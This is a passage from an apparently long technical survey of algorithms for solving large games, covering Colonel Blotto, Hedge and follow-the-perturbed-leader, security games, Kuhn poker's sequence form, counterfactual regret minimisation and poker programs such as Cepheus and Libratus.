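Dividing the five terms by 120 gives the probabilities that field 3 gets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 troops. Suppose it gets one troop, which has probability 48/120. Three troops remain, and dividing the terms of S₂(3) = 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 by 12 gives the probabilities that field 2 gets 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them. If field 2 gets none, field 1 gets all three. The allocation (3, 0, 1) therefore comes up with probability 48/120 · 4/12 = 16/120. Hedge gives it the same probability, because its weight is 4 · 1 · 4 = 16 and the weights of all allocations sum to 120.

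The same recursion finds a best response if we add payoffs instead of multiplying weights, and take the largest term instead of the sum. Against (2, 2, 0) it returns a payoff of 2/3, which (3, 0, 1) achieves. Ahmadinejad and colleagues had used this form of the recursion in their exact algorithm.

### The bill for Colonel Blotto

For 100 troops and 10 fields, filling in the table takes about 41,000 multiplications and as many additions, so a round takes each player roughly 10⁵ steps instead of 4.3 trillion. Each player draws one allocation per round and updates the 1,010 totals. After 23,000 rounds, the expected gap is at most 0.05. At a billion steps a second, this takes about five seconds, compared with six years when the same method looked up payoffs one at a time. In the game with 200 troops, 20 fields and 10²⁷ actions, the table-based method takes little more than a minute.

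By combining this table with a second one that starts from the last field, a player can compute the exact probability that the current mixture puts j troops on field f. From these probabilities, the opponent can compute the exact expected payoff of putting any number of troops on any field. The players can therefore run optimistic Hedge without sampling, and about 1,200 rounds are enough. To play the average strategy, a player picks one of the rounds at random and draws from that round's mixture.

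The recursion takes on the order of n²k steps for n troops and k fields, which is too slow if the "troops" are dollars in an advertising budget of millions. Beaglehole and colleagues use the fact that the sums S_h(m) never fall as m grows, because extra troops never lower a player's payoff, to approximate each S_h by a step function with few steps. The time to reach an ε-equilibrium then grows as k⁴ log⁴n/ε⁶. For n up to about k², a version that takes about nk steps per round is faster. Small errors in the draws do little harm, because if a player's distribution differs from Hedge's by δ, the average regret rises by an amount proportional to δ.

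### Payoffs that depend on a few features

Blotto belongs to a more general class of games in which the payoff is uᵀMv, where u and v are short lists of numbers, called features, that describe the row and the column, and M is a fixed matrix. In Blotto, the features record which of the 1,010 pairs of field and troop count an allocation uses. Any payoff matrix of rank r can be written this way with r features per action.

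The expected payoff then depends on a mixed strategy only through its average features, which in Blotto are 1,010 probabilities. Any weighted average of vectors with d entries is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them, so each player has an exactly optimal strategy that uses at most 1,011 of the 4.3 trillion allocations.

A game with few features can still be hard to solve without a fast way to optimise over them, such as the recursion for Blotto. For example, the hidden-row game has rank 1 because each row has a single feature, which is 1 for the hidden row and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that reads entries still needs order N look-ups to find the hidden row.

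Ahmadinejad and colleagues showed that such an optimiser is also enough to find exact solutions. Their linear program has one unknown for each of a player's 1,010 probabilities, plus the value, but it has a constraint for each of the opponent's allocations. The ellipsoid method can solve it without listing every constraint. For each candidate solution, it needs only one violated constraint, which the opponent's best response supplies. A similar method tests whether the 1,010 numbers come from a real mixed strategy, since every allocation in the mixture must use exactly 100 troops.

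*Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) puts the running time of this method at order n¹²k⁴, or 10²⁸ steps for 100 troops and 10 fields, and replaces it with a linear program of ordinary size. The program is built on a layered graph, where the nodes in layer h record how many troops a colonel has placed on the first h fields. An arrow from one layer to the next represents the troops placed on the next field, so every allocation is a path from 0 to n. A mixed strategy sends one unit of flow through the graph, which linear equations can easily describe. The graph for 100 troops and 10 fields has about 41,000 arrows. The paper also proves that any linear program for Blotto's optimal strategies needs at least order n²k constraints.

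If the troops are divisible, restricting bids to a grid may not give a good approximation, however fine the grid. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) gives an example with two fields. A strategy on a grid puts positive probability on particular bids, so an opponent can turn ties into wins by bidding slightly more. In the example, a player gains 1/12 of the total value this way.

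When the budgets are equal and no field is worth more than half of the total, an exact solution needs no search. Suppose the fields' values vᵢ add up to 1 and each colonel has a budget of 1. If a colonel's bid on field i is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2vᵢ, a bid of s against it wins with probability at most s/(2vᵢ), so it earns at most s/2 on average. The opponent's bids add up to 1, so together they earn at most 1/2 on average. The hard part is drawing bids that have these distributions and always add up to 1. Bichler and Ghosh draw such bids in time proportional to the number of fields. For other budgets and values, they combine multiplicative weights with dynamic programming over a finite set of bids. With 10 fields and ε = 0.05, the main term of their bound is about 3 × 10⁸ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

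When the colonels' interests aren't exactly opposed, finding an equilibrium can be PPAD-hard. Pollatos and Kontogiannis proved that an equilibrium is still easy to approximate if the sum of their payoff matrices has a fixed rank. That rank is 0 in a zero-sum game.

### Adding noise to the totals

For some sets of actions, adding up all the weights is hard even though finding the best action is easy. A method that James Hannan published in 1957 only requires finding the best action. In *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (2005), Kalai and Vempala extended it to large sets of actions and called it follow the perturbed leader.

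The smuggler from the first section has 138 billion routes through a grid of 20 by 20 blocks, but the grid has only 840 streets. Suppose a patrol watches one street per round, and he loses 1 if his route uses it. He keeps a count of past patrols for each street. In every round he adds a fresh random number between 0 and 1/η to each count and takes the route with the smallest total, which any shortest-path program can find.

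Without the noise, the smuggler would be using fictitious play, and an opponent who knew this could catch him every time. The noise makes him less predictable. The proof of the regret bound compares him with an imaginary smuggler who also knows the current round's patrol and takes the route that is best over all rounds so far, including the current one. An induction over the rounds shows that this imaginary smuggler has no regret.

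The real smuggler's noisy counts are a random point in a cube with sides of length 1/η. Adding the current patrol shifts the cube by 1 in one direction, so the old and new cubes overlap in all but a fraction η of their volume. The real and the imaginary smuggler therefore choose alike except with probability η. The price of the noise is that a bad route may look good, which costs at most D/η in total, where D is the largest number of streets on which two routes can differ. In general the bound is

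regret ≤ ηRAT + D/η, which is 2√(DRAT) for the best η.

R is the largest cost in one round, and A is the largest sum of entries in one round's cost vector. For the smuggler, R and A are both 1, and D is 80 because a route uses 40 streets. The average regret falls to 0.05 after 128,000 rounds, with noise of up to 40 per street.

Hedge's bound for 138 billion routes is 5,100 rounds, and Hedge can draw its routes with a recursion over the crossings. The difference between the two algorithms' bounds is larger in Blotto, where follow the perturbed leader's is about 2.9 million rounds and Hedge's is 5,800. Follow the perturbed leader is useful when no such recursion exists.

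Adding noise can also reduce the number of calls to the optimiser. Kalai and Vempala choose the noise once, so that the noisy totals change only when the true totals cross a randomly placed grid line. The smuggler would then need about 3,200 shortest-path computations instead of 128,000. This version is safe only against an opponent who doesn't react to his choices, because one who did could learn the noise from them.

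### Why the √N bound doesn't apply

Hazan and Koren's lower bound rules out algorithms that work with every best-response oracle and run in time much less than √N. The perturbed leader avoids this bound for two reasons. First, the smuggler draws only 840 random numbers, which all 138 billion routes share. In a game without such structure, the algorithm would need N random numbers, one for each action. Second, the noisy totals are still valid input for the optimiser, because they look like a history in which the patrol had watched some streets more often.

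The hard game can't be described with a short list of features. Its long chain of actions, each beating the earlier ones, forms a triangle in the payoff matrix, so the matrix's rank is at least about the length of the chain. That length grows in proportion to √N and is about 21,000 for 4.4 trillion actions. Methods that use features need more computation as the rank grows.

Linear payoffs are sufficient but not necessary. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that gets its noise from invented opposing moves. Suppose there are m columns such that any two rows have different payoffs in at least one of them. The algorithm gives each of these columns a random weight, adds them to the real history and uses an ordinary best-response oracle to find the best row. The regret is of order m√T/δ, where δ is the smallest difference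 between distinct payoffs in any one of the m columns. In the hard game, two rows have different payoffs only in columns whose height lies between theirs, so m is again at least about the length of the chain.

One example from Dudík and colleagues is a seller who sets a separate minimum price for each of 10 bidders. Revenue isn't linear in the prices, because raising one by a single step can lose the sale. With 1,024 possible prices per bidder, there are 2¹⁰⁰ pricing rules. Dudík and colleagues write each price in binary and attach one random number to each of the 100 bits. They then invent bids that change the seller's revenue by exactly this noise. *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which a variant of this method also does better when the best action's total loss is small.

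### Rankings, patrols and missing actions

*Dueling algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) introduced games in which two players solve the same optimisation problem and each wants only to do better than the other. In its main example, two search engines each rank n pages, and a user looking for a random page prefers the engine that ranks it higher. If all pages are equally likely, the ranking (1, 2, 3, …, n) loses to (2, 3, …, n, 1) on every page except page 1. An engine that ranks pages by popularity can therefore lose almost every time when the probabilities are nearly equal. The best reply to standard binary search wins less often, 5/8 of the time.

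The payoff is a sum over pages, so only the n² probabilities of each page taking each position matter. Any table of such probabilities whose rows and columns each sum to 1 comes from some mixture of rankings. This gives a small linear program, because duality replaces the n! constraints, one for each opposing ranking, with a short list of constraints.

Some duels have no known description this short. In one, the players choose trees that encode data, and the feasible mixtures of trees are hard to recognise. For this duel, Immorlica and colleagues instead combine approximate best responses with a version of the perturbed-leader method. Ahmadinejad and colleagues later solved a duel between matchings in a graph, where no small linear program can describe the feasible mixtures but a best matching is easy to find.

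Rankings also show that optimising can be much easier than summing. Finding the best ranking for given totals is an assignment problem, which standard programs solve quickly. Adding up Hedge's weights over all rankings means computing the permanent of a matrix, which is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely. Beaglehole and colleagues draw approximate samples with a Markov chain, which makes many small random changes to a ranking. The running time, of order n⁹, improves on n¹² but, as they say, isn't practical. For Blotto, their simulations suggest that simple Markov chains work badly, because reaching a good allocation requires coordinated changes on many fields.

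In a security game, a defender places guards and an attacker picks a target. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, describes the defender's strategy by the probability that each target has a guard. With 10 guards and 100 targets, there are about 17 trillion placements but only 100 such probabilities.

| Game | Actions | Features | Finding the best action | Adding up all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
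| Blotto, 100 troops, 10 fields | 4.3 trillion | 1,010 | recursion | recursion |
| Routes, 20 by 20 blocks | 138 billion | 840 | shortest path | recursion |
| Guards, 10 for 100 targets | 17 trillion | 100 | take the 10 largest totals | recursion |
| Rankings of 20 pages | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 400 | assignment problem | #P-hard in general |

Real patrols have more constraints. A patrol boat can't jump across a harbour, so its schedule is a path through points in space and time, and the defender's best response is a minimum-cost flow. An air marshal must take flights that connect, and each schedule protects several of them.

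Xu proved that for any set of feasible placements, a fast algorithm for all zero-sum security games exists if and only if there is a fast algorithm for the defender's best response. It follows from the linear program that a fast best-response algorithm is enough. For the converse, solving a game can test whether some mixture of placements protects each target i with probability at least xᵢ. Let the defender lose 1 if the attacker hits target i without a guard and gain 1/xᵢ − 1 if a guard is there. When target i has a guard with probability zᵢ, an attack on it gives her zᵢ/xᵢ − 1 on average. This is at least 0 exactly when zᵢ ≥ xᵢ, so a suitable mixture exists exactly when the value of the game is at least 0. By a classical theorem, a fast algorithm for this test gives a fast algorithm for the best response.

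*GUARD* (2025), a benchmark of such games, notes that in the zero-sum case an attacker gains nothing by learning the defender's mixed strategy in advance. When interests aren't exactly opposed and the defender faces several types of attacker, *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium, even if every guard can protect any target. Finding the best strategy to announce in advance is NP-hard.

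Schwarz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets*, study games in which chance decides which actions a player may use. With 20 actions there are about a million possible sets of available actions, and a plan must name a choice for each set. If the two players' sets are independent, the payoffs depend only on how often each player uses each action overall. Suppose two people play matching pennies, and the player who wins when the coins match can show tails in only 80% of rounds. In equilibrium, he shows tails in 62.5% of the rounds in which he can, or half of all rounds. If he can show tails in only 30% of rounds, he does so whenever he can, his opponent always shows tails, and he wins 30% of rounds.

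Schwarz and colleagues find equilibria with a perturbed-leader method. The gap falls as √(|A| log |A| / T), where |A| is the number of actions, not plans. They also prove that 20 weights are enough to play nearly optimally if the player chooses among the available actions in proportion to their weights.

### Where sums stop helping

The method needs many actions built from few parts. Behnezhad and colleagues point out that a Blotto game with only two fields and arbitrary payoffs on each can encode any payoff matrix. If each colonel has N − 1 troops, each has N allocations, so the payoff table for one field has N² entries, as many as the full matrix.

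A payoff for winning a majority of the fields is not a sum over fields. Ahmadinejad and colleagues introduce Blotto as a contest for a majority, but they solve a game whose payoff is the weighted number of fields won. With three equal fields and equal troops the two versions are equivalent, because a colonel who wins two fields must lose the third. With five fields they differ, because a colonel can win either three or four fields, and only the second version rewards the extra field.

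| Allocation | Fields won | Wins the majority |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 1, 0) | 4 | yes |
| (3, 0, 0, 4, 3) | 2 | no |
| (3, 3, 0, 1, 3) | 3 | yes |
| (3, 0, 3, 4, 0) | 3 | yes |

An even mixture of the first two allocations puts 0, 1, 3 or 4 troops on each field with exactly the same probabilities as an even mixture of the last two. Both mixtures win three fields on average, but the first wins a majority of fields half the time and the second always does. These per-field probabilities are enough to solve ordinary Blotto, but they no longer determine the payoff. A recursion for the best response could track the number of fields won against each opposing allocation, but its table would grow exponentially with the number of those allocations. *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* studies the related goal of reaching a given payoff with a given probability, and finds approximate strategies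 in special cases, such as when a player mixes only two allocations.

The smuggler's game changes in the same way if there are two patrols. When his route passes both, they catch him only once, but a sum over streets counts the capture twice. Xu notes that such interdiction games belong to a general class of games with non-linear payoffs that is EXP-hard to solve, although this doesn't prove that interdiction is that hard.

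Even when payoffs add up, optimising over the parts can be NP-hard. In airport screening, several machines must work together to check one passenger, and each machine can handle only a limited number of passengers. Xu shows that choosing whom to screen includes the independent set problem, an NP-hard graph problem, as a special case. By his equivalence, solving zero-sum games of this kind is also NP-hard in general.

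An approximate optimiser doesn't always solve the problem. If each answer is within a fixed amount of the best total, the error per round stays bounded by that amount. But a relative error grows with the totals, so after 100,000 rounds, 1% of a total can be 1,000. Kalai and Vempala's guarantee for an optimiser that is off by a factor α worsens by a factor of α each round. To stay within 5% over 128,000 rounds, their analysis needs a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Coarser approximations give a useful guarantee only if every part of the answer is within the factor α on average, and a few known algorithms have this property.

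NP-hardness is a worst-case result, however, and integer-programming software often finds the best action quickly on the instances that come up in practice. Dudík and colleagues see this as the main practical appeal of their method, because it needs only one call to such software per round.

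## How are sequential games solved without listing every strategy?

In a card game, a player makes decisions one after another and learns something between them, rather than making them all at once as in Blotto. A pure action is then a complete plan for the whole game, and there are exponentially many such plans. As in Blotto, the payoff is a sum, here over the sequences of moves a plan can lead to, so algorithms can work with the sequences without listing the plans.

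### Kuhn poker as a tree

Harold Kuhn published a tiny version of poker in 1950 that researchers still use as a test case. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card. Player 1 (he) can check or bet one more chip. If he bets, player 2 (she) folds or calls. If he checks, she can check, which ends the game, or bet. If she bets, he folds or calls. A player who folds loses one chip. Otherwise the player with the higher card wins one chip, or two if there was a bet and a call.

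The game tree has a node for every position. Chance deals the cards in one of six ways, and each deal can end in five ways, so the tree has 30 endings. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move can't tell apart. For example, when he holds the queen at his first move, she may have the jack or the king. These two nodes form one information set, so he must choose each action with the same probability at both. Each player has six information sets.

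For each of the three cards, the first player has three plans: bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call. That makes 3³ = 27 complete plans. The second player has two possible replies to a check and two to a bet, so she has four plans per card and 4³ = 64 complete plans. The payoff matrix for this simple game is 27 by 64. With 52 cards of different ranks, it would have about 6 × 10²⁴ rows and 2 × 10³¹ columns.

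A player has perfect recall if he never forgets what he has seen or done. Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a player loses nothing by randomising separately at each information set instead of choosing a whole plan at random before the game starts. Six probabilities then describe any strategy of player 1. They can't serve as the variables of a linear program, however, because the probability that he checks and later calls is the product of two of them.

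### Thirteen numbers per player

The remedy is to use the products of a player's move probabilities as the unknowns, one for each of his sequences. A sequence is the list of a player's own moves up to some point, together with the information sets where he made them. For each card, player 1 has four sequences: check, bet, check-fold and check-call. With three cards and the empty sequence, that makes 13. Player 2 has four replies per card, so she also has 13. With 52 cards, each player has 209.

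Let x(s) be the probability that he makes all the moves in sequence s, provided that chance and the opponent give him the opportunity. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, describe the constraints as a flow of probability down the tree. The flow starts at 1 and splits at every decision:

x(∅) = 1, and for the queen x(check) + x(bet) = x(∅) and x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

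The same equations hold for the jack and the king. Any nonnegative numbers that satisfy these equations come from a real strategy. The expected payoff has one term for each ending of the tree, and it is linear in each player's numbers when the other's are fixed.

The linear program for his best strategy needs one more ingredient, a number w(H) for each of her information sets H. It stands for what he still earns from H onwards if she plays as well as she can, weighted by the probability that he and chance bring the game there. The program is to

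maximise the sum of w(H) over the sets where she may make her first move, subject to the flow equations and, for every set H and every action she has there,

w(H) ≤ Σ p(z)·u(z)·x(z) + Σ w(H′).

The first sum is over the endings z that follow directly from her action. Here p(z) is the probability of chance's moves, u(z) is his payoff, and x(z) is the probability of his sequence. The second sum is over the information sets H′ where she may move next, and it is empty in Kuhn poker because she moves only once. If she holds the queen and faces a bet, folding gives w ≤ (x(jack, bet) + x(king, bet))/6 and calling gives w ≤ (2x(king, bet) − 2x(jack, bet))/6.

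In one optimal solution, the first player bets with every king, a third of the jacks and no queens, and both inequalities then allow w = 2/9. The value of the game to him is −1/18 chip per deal. The sequence-form program has 19 unknowns, 12 inequalities and 7 equations, whereas the program built from the matrix has 28 unknowns and 64 inequalities. In general, the size of the sequence-form program grows linearly with the size of the game tree. I. V. Romanovskii described the sequence form in 1962. Bernhard von Stengel rediscovered it in the 1990s, and he, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo turned it into a practical way to solve games with linear programming.

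### Regret at every information set

Linear-programming software runs out of memory on game trees with billions of nodes. Martin Zinkevich, Michael Johanson, Michael Bowling and Carmelo Piccione introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007 for such games. CFR runs a small regret-minimising algorithm at every information set and coordinates these algorithms through the payoffs they receive.

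The payoff of an action at an information set is its counterfactual value, which is the sum over the set's nodes of the expected payoff after the action, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to that node. The weight excludes the probability of the player's own earlier moves. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, this keeps the updates from vanishing at information sets that the player's strategy rarely reaches.

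The usual local algorithm is regret matching, which needs no learning rate. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published it in 2000. It keeps a running total of each action's regret, the difference between the action's value and the value of the current mixture. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

Suppose both players start Kuhn poker by choosing every move with probability 1/2. The first player checks with the queen, the second player bets, and he must now call or fold. She has the jack or the king, and each case has weight 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12. Folding loses one chip in either case, so it is worth −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so it is worth 0. His current strategy, an even mix of the two, is worth −1/12. His regret is therefore +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so in round 2 he always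 calls.

The mixture's value now passes up the tree to his opening move with the queen. If he checks, her checks cancel out (he beats the jack and loses to the king) and her bets are worth −1/12, so checking is worth −1/12. Betting is worth 1/6, all of it from her folds. Her totals change in the same way, and in round 2 she bets after every check and folds to a bet only with the jack. His opening totals with the queen develop like this:

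| Opening move with the queen | Check | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Value in round 1 | −1/12 | 1/6 |
| Regret in round 1 | −1/8 | 1/8 |
| Value in round 2 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Regret in round 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Total after two rounds | 1/24 | 1/8 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In equilibrium he never bets with the queen, because only the king calls. The negative total from round 1 slows his return to checking. CFR+, Oskari Tammelin's 2014 variant, resets negative totals to zero after every round. The totals are then 1/6 for checking and 1/8 for betting, so he checks with probability 4/7 in round 3.

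The average strategy over the rounds approaches equilibrium, provided the average is taken over the sequence probabilities. In round 2 the player never checks with the queen, so what he would have done after checking in that round has zero weight in the average.

A player's regret over complete plans is at most the sum of the positive local regrets over the information sets that a single plan can reach. Local regret grows as √T, so the duality gap after T rounds is at most of order (S₁ + S₂)/√T, where S₁ and S₂ are the two players' numbers of sequences. In Kuhn poker, bounding every term by its largest possible size gives a gap of at most 13/√T chips, which guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 chips after 1.7 million rounds. Actual runs converge much faster. Each round takes one pass down the tree and one up, and the algorithm stores two numbers per sequence, one for the regret and one for the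 average strategy.

### Hedge over all the plans

Researchers long regarded the matrix of complete plans as useless for computation. Farina, Lee and colleagues showed in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (2022) how to run Hedge on it exactly, in time per round linear in the number of sequences. Against a given opponent, a plan's payoff is the sum of the payoffs of the sequences it contains, so its weight is a product of one factor b(s) per sequence, much as in Blotto.

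To add up the weights of all plans, the algorithm starts at the bottom of the tree. For an information set I,

K(I) = Σₐ b(I, a) · (product of K(I′) over the sets I′ that come next after action a).

If all factors are 1, the recursion counts plans. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has two choices after a check and a bet, so K = 2 there and K = 1·2 + 1 = 3 at his opening decision. The three cards together give 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 plans. Player 2 has (2 · 2)³ = 64. The algorithm then works back down the tree, choosing each action with probability proportional to its term in the sum. In round 1, player 1 therefore checks with probability 2/3, because two of his three plans for each card begin with a check.

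Farina and colleagues can therefore use every guarantee known for Hedge on a matrix. If a plan contains at most M sequences and no decision offers more than A actions, the number of plans N is at most A^M, so ln N is at most M ln A. The regret bound over T rounds is then of order √(T · M ln A), whereas the bound for CFR with regret matching is M√(AT). For optimistic Hedge in Kuhn poker, the bound from the section on multiplicative weights gives a gap of at most 32/T chips, so 3,200 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.01.

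In tests on three- and four-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc poker (a small game with two betting rounds and one public card), the regret of the kernelised method levelled off, while the regret of two CFR variants kept growing. The kernelised method diverged in one game at the largest learning rate. CFR needs no learning-rate tuning, and Farina and colleagues themselves describe it as the fastest approach in practice for most games.

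### Limit hold'em

In January 2015, Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin reported in *Science* that they had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. The game has 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.4 × 10¹³ after merging hands that differ only in the naming of suits. Their program, Cepheus, ran 1,579 rounds of CFR+ in 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. Compression reduced its tables from 262 terabytes to 11.

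The strategy loses at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game to a perfect opponent, averaged over the two seats, so its duality gap is about twice that. The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. A person who played against the strategy twelve hours a day for 70 years couldn't reliably tell such a loss from luck. The strategy also implies that the value of the game is between 88 and 90 thousandths of a big blind in the dealer's favour.

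*Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) describes how Cepheus divided the work among machines by splitting the game tree after the second betting round into a trunk and many subgames. One machine sent the probabilities of reaching the subgames to the others, then waited for them to return values.

### The fastest solvers of 2025 and 2026

Kim and Sandholm go further and split the work at every depth of the tree. They rewrite CFR as multiplications of sparse matrices, one per level, which suit graphics processors. On seven games, their program was up to 3,413 times as fast as the C++ version in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games, and up to 18,889 times as fast as the Python version, with both OpenSpiel versions running on an ordinary processor. The advantage grew with the size of the game. The method doesn't reduce the memory a game requires.

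Most recent work on the algorithm starts from predictive CFR+, which adds the last round's regrets to the totals as a forecast of the next ones. It is the fastest method on most benchmarks other than poker, yet on a game with three actions per player, the gap of its average strategies can fall as slowly as 1/√T over T rounds. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, attribute this to the size of the regret totals. When the totals are large, one more round hardly changes their proportions, so their size acts as an inverse learning rate. Under predictive CFR+ the totals can shrink, and the player's strategy then swings so widely that the opponent's forecasts fail.

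The algorithm IREG-PRM+ shifts the forecast totals by a constant each round so that their size never shrinks. The gap then falls as 1/T, with constants that depend on the game. For sequential games, the proof requires an equilibrium in which neither player's own strategy makes any of that player's information sets unreachable. Kuhn poker has one, because in some equilibria the first player checks each card with positive probability.

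Zhang and colleagues compared four algorithms on six small games, including liar's dice and a version of Battleship, and none was best on all of them. On several games the current strategies converged much faster than the averages, with the gap shrinking by a roughly constant factor per round. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves that the current strategies of IREG-PRM+ converge to an equilibrium in every matrix game, and derives the rate near a unique equilibrium under a condition on the final step size. The condition held in all 184 random games where they could measure the limit, and the predicted rate matched the observed one. A solver that could rely on the current strategy wouldn't have to store the average, but no one has yet proved the same convergence for sequential games.

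One of the most effective improvements is alternation, in which the program updates player 1 and then lets player 2 respond to the new strategy, instead of updating both at once. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, put the gain at one to two orders of magnitude and tested the popular explanation that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect forecast. They gave two algorithms the same information in each round. One added the new regrets permanently to its totals, as alternation does, while the other used them once as a forecast and then discarded them. On a family of two-by-two games, the forecasting version ended with a gap 5 to 154 times as large. Why alternation helps so much is still unexplained.

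### Players who forget, and teams

All these methods need perfect recall. The flow equation for an information set has on one side the single sequence of the player's own moves that led there. If the player has forgotten an earlier move, different sequences can lead to the same set, and then no such equation exists.

Two bridge partners want the same result but can't see each other's cards, so together they are like one player who forgets the first hand when looking at the second. Carminati and colleagues show that any zero-sum game between two teams is equivalent to a two-player game with imperfect recall, and vice versa.

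A team can win more often by coordinating before the game. Suppose Ann sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit, which may be false. Her partner Bob and their opponent Carl then each guess the bit she saw, and the team wins only if Bob is right and Carl is wrong. If Ann and Bob randomise independently, they win at most a quarter of the time, because Carl learns as much from the announcement as Bob does. If they secretly flip a coin beforehand to decide whether Ann will tell the truth, Bob always knows the bit and Carl has to guess, so they win half the time.

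Finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard even for one forgetful player who plays against chance alone, and even if a constant error is acceptable. Carminati and colleagues determined the complexity of deciding whether a team can guarantee a given value when both sides are teams:

| Teammates | Team against one player | Team against team |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a joint random plan before play | NP-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
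| Randomise independently | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle. Σ₂ᵖ contains the complements of the problems in Π₂ᵖ, the class from the section on short strategies.

*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) studies a different model, in which teammates act independently, a table lists all the payoffs, and there is no game tree or hidden information. The goal is only a Nash equilibrium, where no single player gains by deviating, although two teammates might gain by switching together. For two players against two, finding one with inverse-polynomial error is PPAD-complete, as it is in general-sum games. For a team against a single opponent, the problem is complete for CLS, a class inside PPAD that also has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Finding the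 team's best equilibrium is NP-hard. Whether a constant error makes the problem easier for two teams is open.

Real team games can still be solvable if teammates have little private information that they don't share. Carminati and colleagues replace the team with a coordinator who knows only what all its members know. The coordinator tells each member what to do with each card they might hold. It never forgets anything, so CFR applies. Each round takes at most H·(b + 1)^(k+1) work, where H is the number of nodes in the tree, b is the largest number of actions at a node, and k measures how much private information the teammates don't share.

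The value of k affects the method's performance more than the size of the tree does. On a three-player Leduc game with 1.3 million nodes and k = 4, the method took half a minute to reach an error of 0.001, while an earlier method that adds plans one at a time hadn't finished after six hours. On three-player Kuhn poker with 12 cards, which has only 33,001 nodes but k = 24, the new method ran out of memory, while the older one finished in less than a second.

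### Trees too large to visit

Even with perfect recall and two players, the game tree itself can be too large. Heads-up no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the version used in computer competitions, too many for any program to store a number for each.

Abstraction replaces the game with a smaller one, which CFR then solves. In poker, the smaller game groups similar hands into buckets and allows only a few bet sizes. Some abstractions make players forget earlier buckets, which allows finer buckets in later rounds without enlarging the game but loses the guarantees that depend on perfect recall. Running CFR for longer brings the strategy closer to an equilibrium of the small game, but not necessarily to one of the full game, and an opponent may exploit the distinctions that the abstraction ignores.

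Monte Carlo CFR reduces the work per round by sampling only some of the branches and scaling up the results so that the estimated regrets are right on average. In Kuhn poker, a version that draws one deal per round visits a sixth of the tree. The estimates are noisier, so the algorithm needs more rounds, and it still needs a table entry for every information set it visits.

The third method is to compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, and to solve the current part of the game more precisely during play. A chess program can analyse a position without regard to how the game got there, but a program for a game with hidden cards can't, as Kuhn poker shows. Suppose he has bet and she holds the queen. In the equilibrium described earlier he bets with every king and a third of the jacks, so he has the jack a quarter of the time. Calling then earns her ¼ · 2 −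 ¾ · 2 = −1, the same as folding. If a program takes his betting as given, any probability of calling is equally good, including zero. But if she never called with the queen, he could bet with every jack too and raise his average result from −1/18 to 1/18 chip per deal.

Safe subgame solving prevents this by recording what each of his hands earns against her blueprint. When he bets, the jack earns −1 on average and the king 7/6. The program then looks for a strategy for her that gives no hand more than that. If she always calls with the king, calls with the queen with probability c, and folds the jack, his jack earns (−1 − 3c)/2 and his king 1 + c/2. The jack's limit requires c to be at least 1/3 and the king's requires it to be at most 1/3, so c must be 1/3, the equilibrium probability.

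Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, combined all three methods. It computed its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR on an abstraction, typically using 196 machines, and re-solved subgames in finer detail during play. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em. Subgames near the start of a hand are too large to solve to the end, so a program that begins re-solving there has to stop after a few moves and estimate the values of the positions it reaches, for instance with a neural network.

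## How close to equilibrium do neural-network methods get?

Poker programs re-solve subgames by keeping track of every hand the opponent might hold. This is feasible in Texas hold'em, which has only 1,326 such hands, but not in the board game Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. Instead of storing move probabilities in tables, a program can use a neural network to compute them from a description of the position. Training the network on some positions also changes its play in similar ones.

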